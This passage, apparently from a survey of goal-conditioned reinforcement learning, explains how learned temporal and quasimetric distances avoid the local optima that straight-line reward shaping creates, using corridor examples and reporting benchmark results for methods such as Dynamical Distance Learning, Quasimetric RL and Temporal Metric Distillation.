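Finally, the distance has to distinguish the local optimum from the states that lead out of it. Suppose a gate at (6,1) opens only for an agent that has picked up a key. If goals describe only positions, the distance between two attempts that end on the same square is zero, even if the agent picked up the key in only one of them, so the algorithm cannot reward the agent for finding the key.

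Walls can also make the comparison between siblings misleading. Suppose one attempt goes all the way round the bend and ends at (1,2), next to the goal, while the other ends in the trap at (0,0). The first is closer to the goal, so with ε below 2.24 the algorithm ignores it. It learns instead from the second, which earns 0 because its anti-goal is more than 2 squares away.

The NeurIPS meta-review of the three reviews called the approach "somewhat heuristic" and said it was unclear why it worked and where its limits lay. Later appendices add the requested corridor and U-shaped mazes, Grid Oracle and varied starting points. They show where the method starts to struggle but do not prove when it succeeds. The first reviewer raised the paper's score after seeing the U-maze results but still did not fully understand why the method worked there. The second wanted a comparison with algorithms that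 reward randomness in the agent's actions, such as SAC, but the published paper does not include one.

### Later work

Few researchers have since tested Sibling Rivalry, and no large independent comparison has appeared. The main test is in *SIBRE* (Nath, Ray and colleagues, 2020), which proposes rewarding an agent for improving on its past results. At the end of an episode, the agent receives its return minus a running average of earlier returns. The researchers added this reward to Sibling Rivalry in the point maze, using the original code, and trained each version three times for 20,000 episodes. Both versions with the added reward learned the best policy sooner than Sibling Rivalry alone. The experiment shows that other people could reproduce the method's success, though on the same maze and with the same code.

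Competition between attempts predates Sibling Rivalry. *Competitive Experience Replay* (Liu, Trott and colleagues, 2019) addressed learning from a yes-or-no success signal, and Trott and colleagues describe it as using competition to improve hindsight relabelling. A patent on Sibling Rivalry, *Solving sparse reward tasks using self-balancing shaped rewards*, mentions a possible extension in which the reward includes several anti-goals, one for each trap. This would suit mazes with many dead ends, but the distances would need rescaling because each added anti-goal gives the agent more reward for being far away.

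*Magnetic Field-Based Reward Shaping for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2023) uses "anti-goal" in another sense, for an obstacle that a robot arm should not touch. It calculates the reward as if the target and the obstacles were magnets, which requires knowing where the obstacles are. In Sibling Rivalry, the anti-goal is a sibling's final position, which marks a place where the agent tends to stop, and the designer can find it without any knowledge of the obstacles.

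By 2026, researchers were citing the paper more for the problem than for the solution. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite it as evidence that straight-line distance creates traps. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) includes an ant maze with a deliberate trap. A three-block wall stands between the start and the goal, and the reward includes the ant's speed toward the goal, which encourages it to walk into the wall. Reaching the goal brings a single reward of 2,500. The paper's remedy is optimistic exploration, in which the agent favours actions whose value is still uncertain, and it doesn't use a sibling attempt.

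Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021), in *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*, warn that adding anti-goals could keep introducing new local optima, with no guarantee of solving the original task. They have in mind anti-goals that experts choose by hand. Trott and colleagues also recognised the weakness of hand-chosen anti-goals and tried to avoid it by letting the anti-goal move with the policy, but their version has no guarantee either. Hlynsson and Wiskott would rather replace the distance with the number of actions the agent still has to take to reach its goal, estimated from the agent's experience.

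## Learning how many steps separate two states

An agent can estimate the number of steps between two states from its own attempts, without a map. If it was at (3,0) after 4 steps of an attempt and at (6,0) after 9, it took five steps to get from the first square to the second. According to Bohlinger and Peters, Kaelbling showed in 1993 how an agent could use each move to update its estimates of the steps remaining to many goals.

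### Dynamical Distance Learning

Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, trained neural networks to make such estimates, even from camera images. They define the distance from one state to another as the average number of steps the current policy took between them, counting only attempts that visited both. Training repeats four steps:

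1. Run the current policy and store the attempt.
2. Pick a random step i from a recent attempt and a random later step j, and train a network d to predict the gap between them.
3. Choose a goal from the states the agent has recently visited.
4. Train the policy with SAC, using −d(s, g) as the reward at every step.

The second step is ordinary regression, which minimises

L = ½ × the average of [d(sᵢ, sⱼ) − (j − i)]².

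The network must be trained on recent attempts because the number of steps between two states depends on how well the agent currently moves. The policy can still learn from older attempts.

With accurate step counts, this reward creates no local optimum in the corridor. Over 20 steps, the penalties add up to 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 on the shortest route, and to 12 + 13 + 18 × 14 = 277 if the agent walks to (0,0) and waits there. Hartikainen and colleagues proved that if every action has a fixed outcome and each round trains the policy to its optimum, no round makes the agent slower. Once a round brings no improvement, the agent is taking the shortest path.

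The estimates are biased, however, because attempts have a limited length. An untrained agent takes 396 steps on average to get through the corridor, but an attempt of 20 steps cannot record a trip longer than 20. The few attempts that succeed take about 18 steps on average. Hartikainen and colleagues note that the limit pulls the estimates towards zero. They did not find this a major problem, since the bias is smaller over short distances.

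The bias can also change which state seems closer. If every attempt starts at (3,0), the agent cannot reach the closed end at (0,0) before step 3, so it has at most 17 steps left to reach the goal from there. Averaged over all recorded trips by an untrained agent, the closed end is about 16 steps from the goal and the start about 18, although the start is three steps closer. If attempts began on random squares, the averages would be about 19 and 17, in the right order. Hartikainen and colleagues used random starts to test their method in an S-shaped maze, and the learned distances reflected the paths around the walls.

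The loss also counts every visit to a state, not just the first. An agent that walks from the start to (0,0) in three steps and waits there until step 20 records every gap from 3 to 20 steps, for an average of 11.5.

### Ten choices by a human operator

In the main experiment, a robot hand with nine joints had to turn a valve by 180 degrees, using camera images of 32 × 32 pixels. Nobody wrote a reward function. Every 10,000 steps, an operator compared the current goal image with the final images of the last ten attempts and chose the one closest to the desired result as the new goal. The operator made ten choices in the first four hours, and the hand learned the task in eight hours.

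It did about as well as a hand trained with SAC using a reward based on the true valve angle. It also matched VICE, an earlier method that needs example images of the finished task (20 in this case).

Hartikainen and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time in a simulated version of the task:

| Version | Learned from joint and valve positions | Learned from images |
|---|---|---|
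| Learned distance as reward | yes | yes |
| Policy moves to the state with the smallest distance | no | no |
| Distance learned by updating each estimate from the next one | no | no |
| −1 per step with relabelling | yes | no |

The last row is consistent with the success of relabelling on other robot arms, because those goals were three numbers giving an object's position, whereas here a goal was an image of 3,072 numbers. On every simulated walking task except a one-legged hopper, the method did better with 100 choices generated by a program than an earlier method did with 750 comparisons.

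### A short path that may fail

The second row of the table raises a question, since moving to the state with the smallest distance seems a natural way to use a distance. Hartikainen and colleagues give an example where it goes wrong. An agent at a fork has two ways to its goal:

- The risky path takes two steps. After the first step, the agent reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise falls into a dead end that it can never leave.
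- The safe path takes three steps and always succeeds.

The learned distance along the risky path is 2 for any p, because the average includes only attempts that reach the goal. Even if 99 attempts in 100 end in the dead end, the one that succeeds takes two steps. An agent that follows the shortest learned distance therefore always takes the risky path.

In this case the agent uses the distance as a value: it compares the distances after each available move and takes the smallest. When the distance is a reward, the agent instead adds up the distances of all the states it passes through, including any it visits after something has gone wrong. Suppose an attempt lasts 20 steps and the network gives the dead end a distance D. The safe path costs 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. The risky path costs 1 for the state halfway, and a failed attempt then costs D for each of the remaining 19 steps, so the average cost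 is

1 + 19 × (1 − p) × D.

If D is 20, the agent prefers the safe path unless p is above about 99.5%. If D is 1, that threshold drops to about 89%. If D is 0, the agent always takes the risky path.

The correction therefore works only if the network gives the dead end a large distance. No attempt leads from the dead end to the goal, so the training data contain no example of that distance, and the network's output depends on how it generalises from other states. The formal argument in the paper's appendix does not solve this problem, because it assigns no penalty to terminal states. If the dead end is terminal, the risky path still scores better for every p.

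A sparse reward with discounting handles the example without a correction. As *GTRL* (2026) explains, the value of a state is then the probability of reaching the goal if the attempt could end at every step with probability 1 − γ. The risky path is worth pγ² and the safe path γ³, so the risky path is better only when p is greater than γ. The value therefore accounts for both the length of the trip and the chance of completing it. The agent still has the usual difficulty of finding a sparse reward.

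The risky-path example does not explain the failures in the valve task, because the simulated hand's actions had fixed outcomes. Hartikainen and colleagues say they do not fully understand why summing the distances worked better there.

### How soon and how reliably

In ChronoSRL (Bohlinger and Peters, September 2026), the agent learns a distance in time but doesn't use it to choose actions. One network turns a state and a short sequence of actions into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a goal. Training fits the straight-line distance between the two lists to κτ, where τ is the number of steps until the agent first reached the goal and κ = −ln γ. With γ = 0.999, a goal 200 steps away has a target distance of about 0.2.

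The training data also include goals that the agent did not reach within 1,000 steps and goals taken from other attempts. A second loss pushes the predicted distances to these goals to at least 1,000 steps. Without it, the predicted distances in a maze reflected the straight line through the walls instead of the agent's travel time.

Two further outputs of the network determine the policy:

- The first predicts, for each future step, the chance that the agent arrives then if it has not arrived already. From these chances the researchers calculate the expected discounted waiting time, in which an attempt that never arrives counts as waiting for the full 1,000 steps.
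- The second predicts how likely the agent is to be near the goal at each future step.

Suppose two actions both reach the goal after exactly 200 steps when they succeed, but one succeeds in 90% of attempts and the other in 10%. Both have a learned distance of 0.2, but their expected waits are 226 and 587 discounted steps, so the policy chooses the reliable one. In the two-path example, with a limit of 20 steps and no discounting, the expected wait is 2p + 20(1 − p) on the risky path and 3 on the safe one. The risky path is better only if p is above 17/18, or about 94%.

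Bohlinger and Peters compared ChronoSRL with three other methods that learn without rewards, including contrastive learning. In four mazes with a simulated four-legged robot, ChronoSRL reached the goal in 98% or 99% of test episodes, while the best of the other methods reached it in 56% to 92%, depending on the maze. The policy did not learn at all when trained to minimise the learned distance directly, although in the hardest maze that distance's ranking of positions agreed closely with the number of steps the agent needed (a rank correlation of 0.93).

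The second output matters for tasks with momentum. Without it, a simulated humanoid often overshot its goal and fell, and it spent about 40% less time at the goal.

ChronoSRL still learns only from attempts that make some progress. It failed at arm tasks where the goal was an object's position, because the object rarely moved. The contrastive methods did not fail at these tasks.

A learned distance can also rate recorded behavior. *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control* (2026) scores a recorded stretch of k steps as the reduction in distance to the goal minus k. In the corridor, three steps right from the start score 3 − 3 = 0, and three steps left score −3 − 3 = −6. The policy then learns more from the stretches with higher scores.

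### Distances from the layout of the state space

The methods so far learn from recorded times between states. Another approach learns a representation of the whole environment from single steps and measures distances in it. The Laplacian representation, which Mahadevan proposed in 2005, treats each state as a point in a network and links states that are one step apart. The Laplacian is a matrix that records these links. Each of its eigenvectors gives every state a number, and when the eigenvalue is small, the numbers change slowly between linked states. A state's representation is the list of its numbers in the few eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, leaving out the first, which gives every state the same number.

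Earlier researchers assumed that states with similar lists were easy to reach from each other, and used the straight-line distance between lists as a reward. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this assumption is often false. Their correction divides each number by the square root of its eigenvalue:

φᵢ(s) = vᵢ(s) / √λᵢ.

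This gives more weight to the eigenvectors that change slowly, which describe the overall layout. The table shows the effect in the corridor with two eigenvectors.

| Square | Steps to the goal | Plain distance | Corrected distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), closed end | 14 | 0.73 | 3.47 |
| (3,0), start | 11 | 0.71 | 3.13 |
| (6,0), before the bend | 8 | 0.82 | 2.68 |
| (6,2), after the bend | 6 | 0.75 | 2.16 |
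| (3,2), upper arm | 3 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| (0,2), goal | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Like the straight-line distance, the plain distance rises from the start to the bend, so a reward based on it would also discourage the detour. The corrected distance falls all the way. Adding more eigenvectors does not fix the plain distance. With all fourteen, every pair of different squares is √2 apart.

When the corrected distance uses all the eigenvectors, its square is proportional to the average time a random walker takes to get from one state to the other and back. In the corridor, the round trip between the start and the goal takes 396 + 264 = 660 steps on average, and the one between the closed end and the goal takes 840. Both are 60 times the length of the route. The ratio is the same because the corridor has only one route between any two places. Where there are several routes, a random walker gets across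 more easily, and the distance is smaller than the length of the shortest route suggests.

In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested the correction in two grid mazes, with 391 and 611 states, and two mazes with continuous movement. Half of the reward was −1 per step until arrival, and the other half was minus the learned distance. Agents with the corrected distance reached the same performance as agents with the plain one in fewer than half as many steps. They also did better than agents with straight-line shaping or no shaping. Replacing the learned eigenvectors with exact ones made little difference to either version, so the plain version's weakness comes from its definition, not its training.

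Wang and colleagues also compare their approach with regression on step counts, arguing that the number of steps between two states in one attempt is a very noisy measure of the travel time between them. They point out that Hartikainen and colleagues showed their learned distance only in a simple S-shaped maze. The method of Wang and colleagues needs a broad sample of single steps from the whole maze, and its performance dropped when the sample was so concentrated in the dead ends that it left parts of the maze unconnected. It also assumes that the agent can undo every move, because it uses round-trip time, which is the same in both directions.

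Shehmar, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) use the corrected representation for planning in *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning*. They group states that are close together in it and use the centres of the groups as subgoals. A standard shortest-path search chooses the sequence of subgoals, and a short-range planner works out the actions between them. Their agent did better than common methods without a planner on selected tasks from OGBench, a benchmark for agents that learn to reach goals from recorded attempts.

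### Rewarding where an action leads

Straight-line distance can also give some indication of how many steps remain if it is measured from the agent's likely future states instead of its present one. In *Occupancy Reward Shaping*, Venugopal, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a fixed set of recorded attempts to train a model that generates the states that follow an action, with sooner states counting more. The reward for the action is minus the average squared straight-line distance between these states and the goal.

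Suppose the recorded agent always walks the corridor's route and then stays at the goal. With γ = 0.99, the reward for the next move along the route is −2.30 at the closed end, −2.10 at the start and −1.26 at (6,0), so it rises at each stage. With γ = 0.9, the model gives less weight to the distant future, and the reward is −13.8 at the closed end but −15.9 at the start. The order is wrong again because the penalty for the trip round the bend now outweighs the benefit of arriving.

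Venugopal and colleagues prove that their reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but the proof assumes that straight-line distance ranks states in the same order as the number of steps does. That is false in the corridor and in most mazes, so in those environments the evidence for the method is experimental.

The experiments used 13 sets of recorded attempts from OGBench, covering mazes, block stacking and puzzles. The same learning algorithm averaged 44.2% success with the new reward and 20.0% with the sparse one. In the largest maze, success rose from 0% to 56%. Go-Fresh, which builds a graph of the recorded states and searches it for shortest paths, averaged 35.8%. It did better than the new reward in one maze with especially poor recordings, 38% to 22%. A reward based on straight-line distance did worse than the sparse reward.

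The researchers also used their reward directly as a value on a task with several objects to manipulate, and success fell. They suspect that the individual estimates are too noisy. This explanation fits the failure of the greedy version in the valve task, where each action had a fixed outcome, and it may answer the question Hartikainen and colleagues left open. Summing a reward over many steps averages out some of the errors, but a policy that compares single distances relies on very small differences between neighbouring states.

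### Looking like the goal

A measure of closeness can create a local optimum even when it doesn't involve space. In *FOUNDER*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained agents to follow instructions such as "run", given as text or video. A model trained on videos and language interprets the instruction, and another network converts the result into a goal state inside a world model, a network that simulates the agent's environment. The agent then practises reaching that state in the simulation.

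A common reward for goal-conditioned agents is the similarity between the agent's state and the goal state. The researchers found that agents exploited this reward, especially in locomotion tasks. An agent told to run could match the look of the goal while staying in place. They replaced the similarity with a network's prediction of how many steps separate the two states. For two states from the same recording, the network learns to predict the number of steps between them as a fraction of the recording's length. For two states from different recordings, it learns to predict the maximum, 1, even though some of those states may be close. The reward is the negative of the prediction.

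The predictor builds on LEXA, a 2021 system that built on the work of Hartikainen and colleagues. According to *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026), LEXA trained a similar network on pairs of states from imagined attempts.

The table gives scores for some of the text instructions, where 0 is a random policy and 1 an expert.

| Task | Reward for similarity | Reward for temporal distance |
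|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, stand | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Two-legged walker, walk | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| Cheetah, run | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Kitchen robot, turn on a burner | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Average of all 19 tasks | 0.52 | 0.81 |

Similarity works well when the task is to reach a fixed pose or arrangement, because looking like the goal is then nearly the same as achieving it. It fails when a motionless agent can look much like a moving one. On seven of the movement tasks, the rank correlation with the true rewards was 0.54 for temporal distance and −0.02 for similarity. Every attempt that temporal distance classed as a success was one, but it missed about half of the successes.

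The temporal distance did not help every method. When the researchers added it to GenRL, an earlier system that trains an agent to match a video step by step, the average score was 0.59, compared with 0.60 without it. GenRL has no single goal state, so a count of the remaining steps is less useful.

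## Quasimetric value functions

Distances between states constrain one another. If the start of the corridor is 3 steps from (6,0), and (6,0) is 8 steps from the goal, then the start is at most 11 steps from the goal. Some networks satisfy this constraint whatever their weights are, so they can infer long distances from short ones.

### The shape of an optimal distance

Suppose the agent receives −1 per step until it reaches the goal, without discounting. The optimal value V*(s, g) is then minus the number of steps on the shortest route from s to g. Write d*(s, g) for that number of steps. For any third state w,

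d*(s, g) ≤ d*(s, w) + d*(w, g).

Shortest distances satisfy the triangle inequality. The shortest distance to a goal g is at most the shortest distance to any state w plus the shortest distance from w to g, because going to w first is one way of getting to g.

The distance between two states can depend on the direction of travel. Suppose an agent at the goal square (0,2) can drop over the wall to (0,0) in one step but cannot climb back. The distance from (0,2) to (0,0) is then 1, and the distance back is 14. The drop also shortens the trip from the goal to the start from 11 steps to 4, but the trip from the start to the goal still takes 11.

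A quasimetric is a distance that may differ between the two directions. It is never negative, is zero from a state to itself, and obeys the triangle inequality. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) proved that quasimetrics are exactly the negatives of optimal goal-reaching values. The argument above shows that the negative of every optimal value function is a quasimetric. For the converse, we can consider any quasimetric d and an environment where the agent can jump from any state s to any state g with reward −d(s, g). By the triangle inequality, no series of jumps earns more total reward than the direct jump, so the optimal value is −d(s, g).

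The equivalence holds only for optimal values. The trapped agent from the earlier sections may reach (6,0) from (3,0) in 3 steps when its goal is (6,0), and it may reach (0,2) from (6,0) in 8 steps. But if it starts at (3,0) with (0,2) as its goal, it walks to the closed end and never arrives. Its travel times violate the triangle inequality, because the direct trip takes infinitely long while the two legs through (6,0) total 11 steps.

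### Why an exact distance has no trap

If every action has a fixed outcome, the first move of a shortest route to a goal n steps away leads to a state n − 1 steps away. Every state from which the goal can be reached therefore has an action that lowers the step distance by one, and an agent that always takes such an action arrives in n steps. At the closed end of the corridor, a step to the right lowers the step distance from 14 to 13, although it raises the straight-line distance.

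The triangle inequality alone does not remove local optima, because straight-line distance satisfies it too. By the equivalence theorem, straight-line distance is the correct cost in an environment where the agent can pass through walls. To remove the local optima, the distance must also match the moves the agent can make.

Requiring the distance to be the same in both directions can bring the trap back. The drop from (0,2) to (0,0) takes one step, so a symmetric distance consistent with this puts the closed end at most 1 step from the goal. The start would then be at most 4 steps from the goal by way of the closed end, and the agent would turn left.

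### Learning long distances from single steps

Quasimetric RL, the method of Wang and colleagues, trains a quasimetric network d with one objective and one constraint:

- Make the average of d(s, g) over random pairs of states as large as possible.
- For every observed step from s to s′, keep d(s, s′) no larger than the cost of that step.

Wang and colleagues compare this to pulling apart two objects connected by several chains. The objects can move apart only until the shortest chain is taut, so their final distance is the length of that chain. In the corridor, eleven links of length 1 join the start to the goal. The triangle inequality keeps the distance from exceeding 11, and pushing the states apart raises it to 11. If the wall had an opening at (3,1), a chain of five links would pull tight first, and the distance would be 5.

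The method needs only recordings that include each step along the route, not a complete trip, so it avoids the bias that short attempts cause in recorded times. Bumping into a wall adds no constraint because the agent stays in the same state, and the distance from a state to itself is already zero.

Wang and colleagues prove that the learned distance is exactly the optimal one under these assumptions:

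- Every action has a fixed outcome.
- The network can represent every quasimetric.
- The constraint holds for every possible step.
- Training samples all the pairs of states that matter.

The true distance gives the largest average because it is allowed and no allowed distance can exceed the length of the shortest path.

A second theorem covers a network that can approximate any quasimetric closely and may exceed each step's cost by up to ε. If every step costs 1, the learned distance is never more than (1 + ε) times the true one. The share of pairs for which it falls short of this ceiling by more than δ is at most

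(ε / δ) × the average true distance.

Without the drop, the average distance between two random squares in the corridor is about 5 steps. With ε = 0.01, at most 5% of pairs can fall short by more than one step. Wang and colleagues set ε to 0.25 in their experiments and enforced the constraint only on average. Even if the constraint held for every step, the bound on the share of pairs that fall short by more than one step would be above 100%, so it would not rule out any outcome.

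### Networks that obey the triangle inequality

Quasimetric RL uses an interval quasimetric embedding, which Wang and Isola (2022) introduced in *Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings*. An encoder network maps each state to a table of numbers. To find the distance from state x to state y, the method draws an interval at each position in the table from x's number up to y's, or no interval if y's number is not larger. It then measures the total length that the intervals in each row cover, counting overlaps once. In the version that *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) describes, the distance is the sum of these lengths.

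Two rows with one number each are enough to represent the drop:

| Row | Closed end (0,0) | Goal (0,2) | Length from closed end to goal | Length from goal to closed end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Distance | | | 14 | 1 |

The triangle inequality holds whatever numbers the table contains. The interval from x to z always lies within the union of the intervals from x to y and from y to z, so a detour through y cannot be shorter. Most of the later methods below instead use a metric residual network. This network adds a one-directional term to an ordinary symmetric distance, as Kang, Kim and Oh (2026) explain in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*.

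To choose actions, Quasimetric RL also trains a network to predict the state that follows each action, and a policy to pick actions whose predicted next state is close to the goal. By the triangle inequality, if the predicted and actual next states are within δ of each other in both directions, the prediction error changes the distance to any goal by at most δ. In the corridor, if the distances are otherwise exact, a prediction error below half a step cannot change which move looks best.

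### Experiments with Quasimetric RL

Wang and colleagues first tested the method on MountainCar, in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. Gravity makes the car's distances highly asymmetric. The researchers divided position and velocity into 160 bins each and trained every method on about 200,000 recorded random steps. In the table, an agent with exact distances scores 100.

| Method | Reaching the hilltop | Reaching nine other states |
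|---|---|---|
| Quasimetric RL | 96 | 86 |
| Same objective, symmetric distance | 96 | 73 |
| Q-learning with relabelling | 89 | 22 |
| Q-learning with relabelling, quasimetric network | 96 | 86 |
| Contrastive learning | 84 | 54 |
| Contrastive learning, quasimetric network | 84 | 72 |

Q-learning updates its estimate for each state using its estimate for the next state. Here the quasimetric network helped Q-learning as much as the new objective did, though learning was slower. The symmetric distance was good enough for the goal at the hilltop but not for the more varied goals.

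On maze2d, a set of mazes with recorded attempts, a score of 100 matches a hand-written controller. With random goals, Quasimetric RL averaged 163, against 151 for contrastive learning. With the benchmark's fixed goals, it averaged 142, against 106 for the best other method that learned a value function. In the U-shaped maze, however, it scored 72 against that method's 101, with wide variation between runs.

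The learned distance also helped existing planners. MPPI, which simulates many action sequences, averaged 16 on the fixed goals with the environment's true dynamics and 51 with the learned distance.

In experiments where the agent collected its own data, a simulated robot arm learned to push an object with 4.9 times fewer samples than contrastive learning needed, and to slide one with 2.7 times fewer. None of the other methods learned either task. DDPG with a quasimetric network was among the worst, although quasimetric Q-learning had done well on MountainCar. Wang and colleagues attribute its poor result to DDPG having to estimate the values of its current, imperfect policy, which may not form a quasimetric.

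### When luck looks like a short route

Quasimetric RL treats any step the agent has observed as one it can repeat at will, which can create a new trap when transitions are random. Suppose a gust of wind at the start of the corridor carries the agent to a ledge one time in a hundred, whatever move it makes, and the ledge is one step from the goal. After one observed gust, the learned distance from the start to the ledge is at most 1, so the start appears to be 2 steps from the goal. The next square to the right then appears to be 3 steps from the goal, by way of the start. An agent that follows these distances stays at the start and waits 100 steps on average for a gust, although it could walk to the goal in 11.

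Averaging recorded times does not solve the problem. Suppose the recorded agent always sets off along the route, so it reaches the ledge only when a gust carries it there. Its trips from the start to the ledge then take 1 step, as do its trips from the ledge to the goal, but its trips from the start to the goal average 10.9 steps. These averages violate the triangle inequality, since 10.9 is more than 1 + 1. A network constrained to satisfy it cannot fit them. The risky path in the previous section misled a learned distance for the same reason.

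Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, define a distance that counts both the time a trip takes and its chance of success. Let p(g | s) be the discounted share of its future that the agent spends at g after starting from s. The successor distance is

d(s, g) = the minimum over policies of log [p(g | g) / p(g | s)].

Dividing by p(g | g) cancels the effect of how long the agent stays at g or how often it returns. For a given policy, the distance is therefore minus the logarithm of the average of γ^T, where T is the number of steps until the agent first reaches g and γ^T is 0 if it never does. When actions have fixed outcomes, dividing the distance by −log γ gives the number of steps.

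The triangle inequality now holds even when outcomes depend on chance, because an agent can always go to w first and then on to g. The average of γ^T for that plan is the product of the averages for the two legs, and the best plan's average is at least as high. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum.

The table compares the three measures in the corridor with the gust, using γ = 0.99 and converting successor distances to steps.

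| Trip | Average recorded time | Quasimetric RL | Successor distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to ledge | 1 | 1 | 69 |
| Ledge to goal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Start to goal | 10.9 | 2 | 10.9 |

The best way to reach the ledge is to wait for a gust, which takes 100 steps on average. The successor distance is shorter because discounting gives more weight to early arrivals.

### From contrastive learning to a distance

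Contrastive learning, described in the section on sparse rewards, nearly provides the successor distance. Its score estimates log [p(g | s, a) / p(g)], where p(g) is the average share over all recorded states. The negative of this score is not a quasimetric, because the distance from a state to itself is not zero. Myers and colleagues subtract the score at s from the score at the goal itself, which cancels the unknown p(g) and leaves the successor distance.

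The Contrastive Metric Distillation method has two versions. One builds a quasimetric network into the contrastive score and trains everything together. The other trains ordinary contrastive features and then fits a quasimetric network to the distances they imply. Both then train a policy to choose the actions with the smallest distances.

In a two-dimensional navigation task, the recordings contained four kinds of one-way paths, and the agent had to join pieces of different paths to reach many of its goals. It reached about 80% of random goals, against about 50% for the best earlier method. On a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, the one-step version averaged 81% success across six datasets of maze recordings, against 69% for Quasimetric RL and 67% for contrastive learning. This comparison used deliberately small networks, so it shows the benefit of the distance only at that size.

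The distance is defined for the best policy but estimated from recordings of the policy that collected the data. If the recorded agent usually turned left at the start and so rarely reached the goal, the estimated distance is too long.

### Correcting for the recorded policy

Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, remove this bias by adding two rules to a contrastive quasimetric. They call the method Temporal Metric Distillation. It treats a pair (s, a), meaning "in state s, having chosen action a", as a point of its own between s and the next state s′:

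- Choosing an action costs nothing: d(s, (s, a)) = 0 for every action.
- The distance after choosing an action must match the average over what can happen next: exp(−d((s, a), g)) = γ × the average of exp(−d(s′, g)).

The first rule and the triangle inequality together make d(s, g) no larger than d((s, a), g) for any action a. The distance from the start is therefore no larger than the distance after a step to the right, even if the recorded agent almost always went left. The second rule accounts for chance by averaging over outcomes. For a step to the right in the corridor with the gust, these are a 1% chance of the ledge and a 99% chance of the next square, which again gives 10.9 steps.

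Myers and colleagues proved that applying these rules repeatedly leads to the optimal successor distance if the policy that collected the data tries every action in every state. In practice, they add the rules as penalties and choose the weight based on how much randomness and path-joining they expect in the environment.

The experiments used OGBench. In its "teleport" mazes, teleporters send the agent to random destinations. In its "stitch" datasets, every recorded attempt is short, and the agent has to combine several to reach its goal. The table shows success rates in percent. GCIVL learns a value function without a quasimetric network.

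| Dataset | Temporal Metric Distillation | Contrastive Metric Distillation | Contrastive learning | Quasimetric RL | GCIVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, teleport, stitch | 29 | 16 | 4 | 9 | 44 |
| Ant, teleport, exploratory data | 50 | 0 | 20 | 2 | 32 |
| Ant, large maze, stitch | 37 | 29 | 11 | 18 | 19 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 9 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Quasimetric RL did badly in both teleport mazes, as the gust example suggests. But GCIVL beat Temporal Metric Distillation in the first maze, so modelling chance correctly is not the only thing that matters there. Removing either rule or the contrastive loss from Temporal Metric Distillation lowered its success in that maze towards the level of the older methods.

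### Updates that span many steps

The averaging rule passes information back one step at a time. If the goal is thousands of steps away, small errors accumulate along the route. Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, apply the rule over longer stretches. Their method, Multistep Quasimetric Estimation, appeared in November 2025. It picks a waypoint k steps ahead in the same recorded attempt and adjusts the distance so that

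exp(−d((s, a), g)) matches the average of γᵏ × exp(−d(waypoint, g)).

In most of the experiments, the waypoint was the next state 20% of the time. Otherwise, the researchers drew k at random with an average of about 20 and never placed the waypoint past the goal.

This method has a weaker guarantee than Temporal Metric Distillation. A waypoint 20 steps ahead depends on how the recorded agent behaved in between, so the method is no longer designed to find the exact optimum. Zheng and colleagues proved only that, with a finite set of states and full coverage of actions, the resulting policy is at least as good as the recorded one.

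Across 19 OGBench datasets, the new method averaged 36% success, against 19% for the two-level method HIQL, 13% for Temporal Metric Distillation and 10% for Quasimetric RL. The researchers also built a "colossal" maze that can take a simulated ant 4,000 steps to cross. Trained only on short recorded attempts, the new method reached 28% of the goals there, and none of the others exceeded 0.5%. In a giant maze with a simulated humanoid, its success rate was 26.5% with the mixed waypoints, 1.7% with a fixed 50 steps and zero with single steps.

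Zheng and colleagues also trained a real robot arm on recordings of single tasks. They then gave it a photograph of the finished scene as its goal and made 15 attempts at each task:

| Task | Multistep Quasimetric Estimation | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Move one object | 12 | 10 |
| Move two objects | 10 | 6 |
| Move three objects | 4 | 1 |
| Move four objects | 2 | 0 |
| Open a drawer and put an object in it | 5 | 1 |

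None of the recorded attempts combined several tasks, so the arm had to combine them itself. HIQL was much better on some simulated manipulation tasks with camera images, including a puzzle it solved in 60% of attempts, against 18%. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) adds that multistep quasimetric methods usually assume more about the structure of the task than one-step methods do, and can perform worse when a quasimetric does not fit that structure.

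### Distances from what the agent can reach in a fixed time

*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) distinguishes methods that build the triangle inequality into the network, as all the methods above do, from methods that use it when updating values or when planning at test time. Two other 2026 papers change what else the network learns or what the inequality is used for.

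Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026), in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry from Finite-Time Reachability*, start from a gap in Quasimetric RL, which limits the distance only along recorded steps, so the network has to extrapolate how the distance changes in other directions. An earlier method, EikHiQRL, fills this gap by making the distance change at the same rate everywhere, as if the agent could move equally fast in every direction. This is wrong for a car, which cannot move directly sideways but can shift sideways over a longer time by turning, driving forward, turning back and reversing, as in parallel parking.

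Their method, ReQRL, therefore looks k steps ahead. It uses the recordings to estimate which displacements the agent's controls can produce in that time. It requires the largest drop in distance over any of these displacements to equal the time spent. The researchers used k = 1 for a ball, 12 for an ant and 48 for a humanoid.

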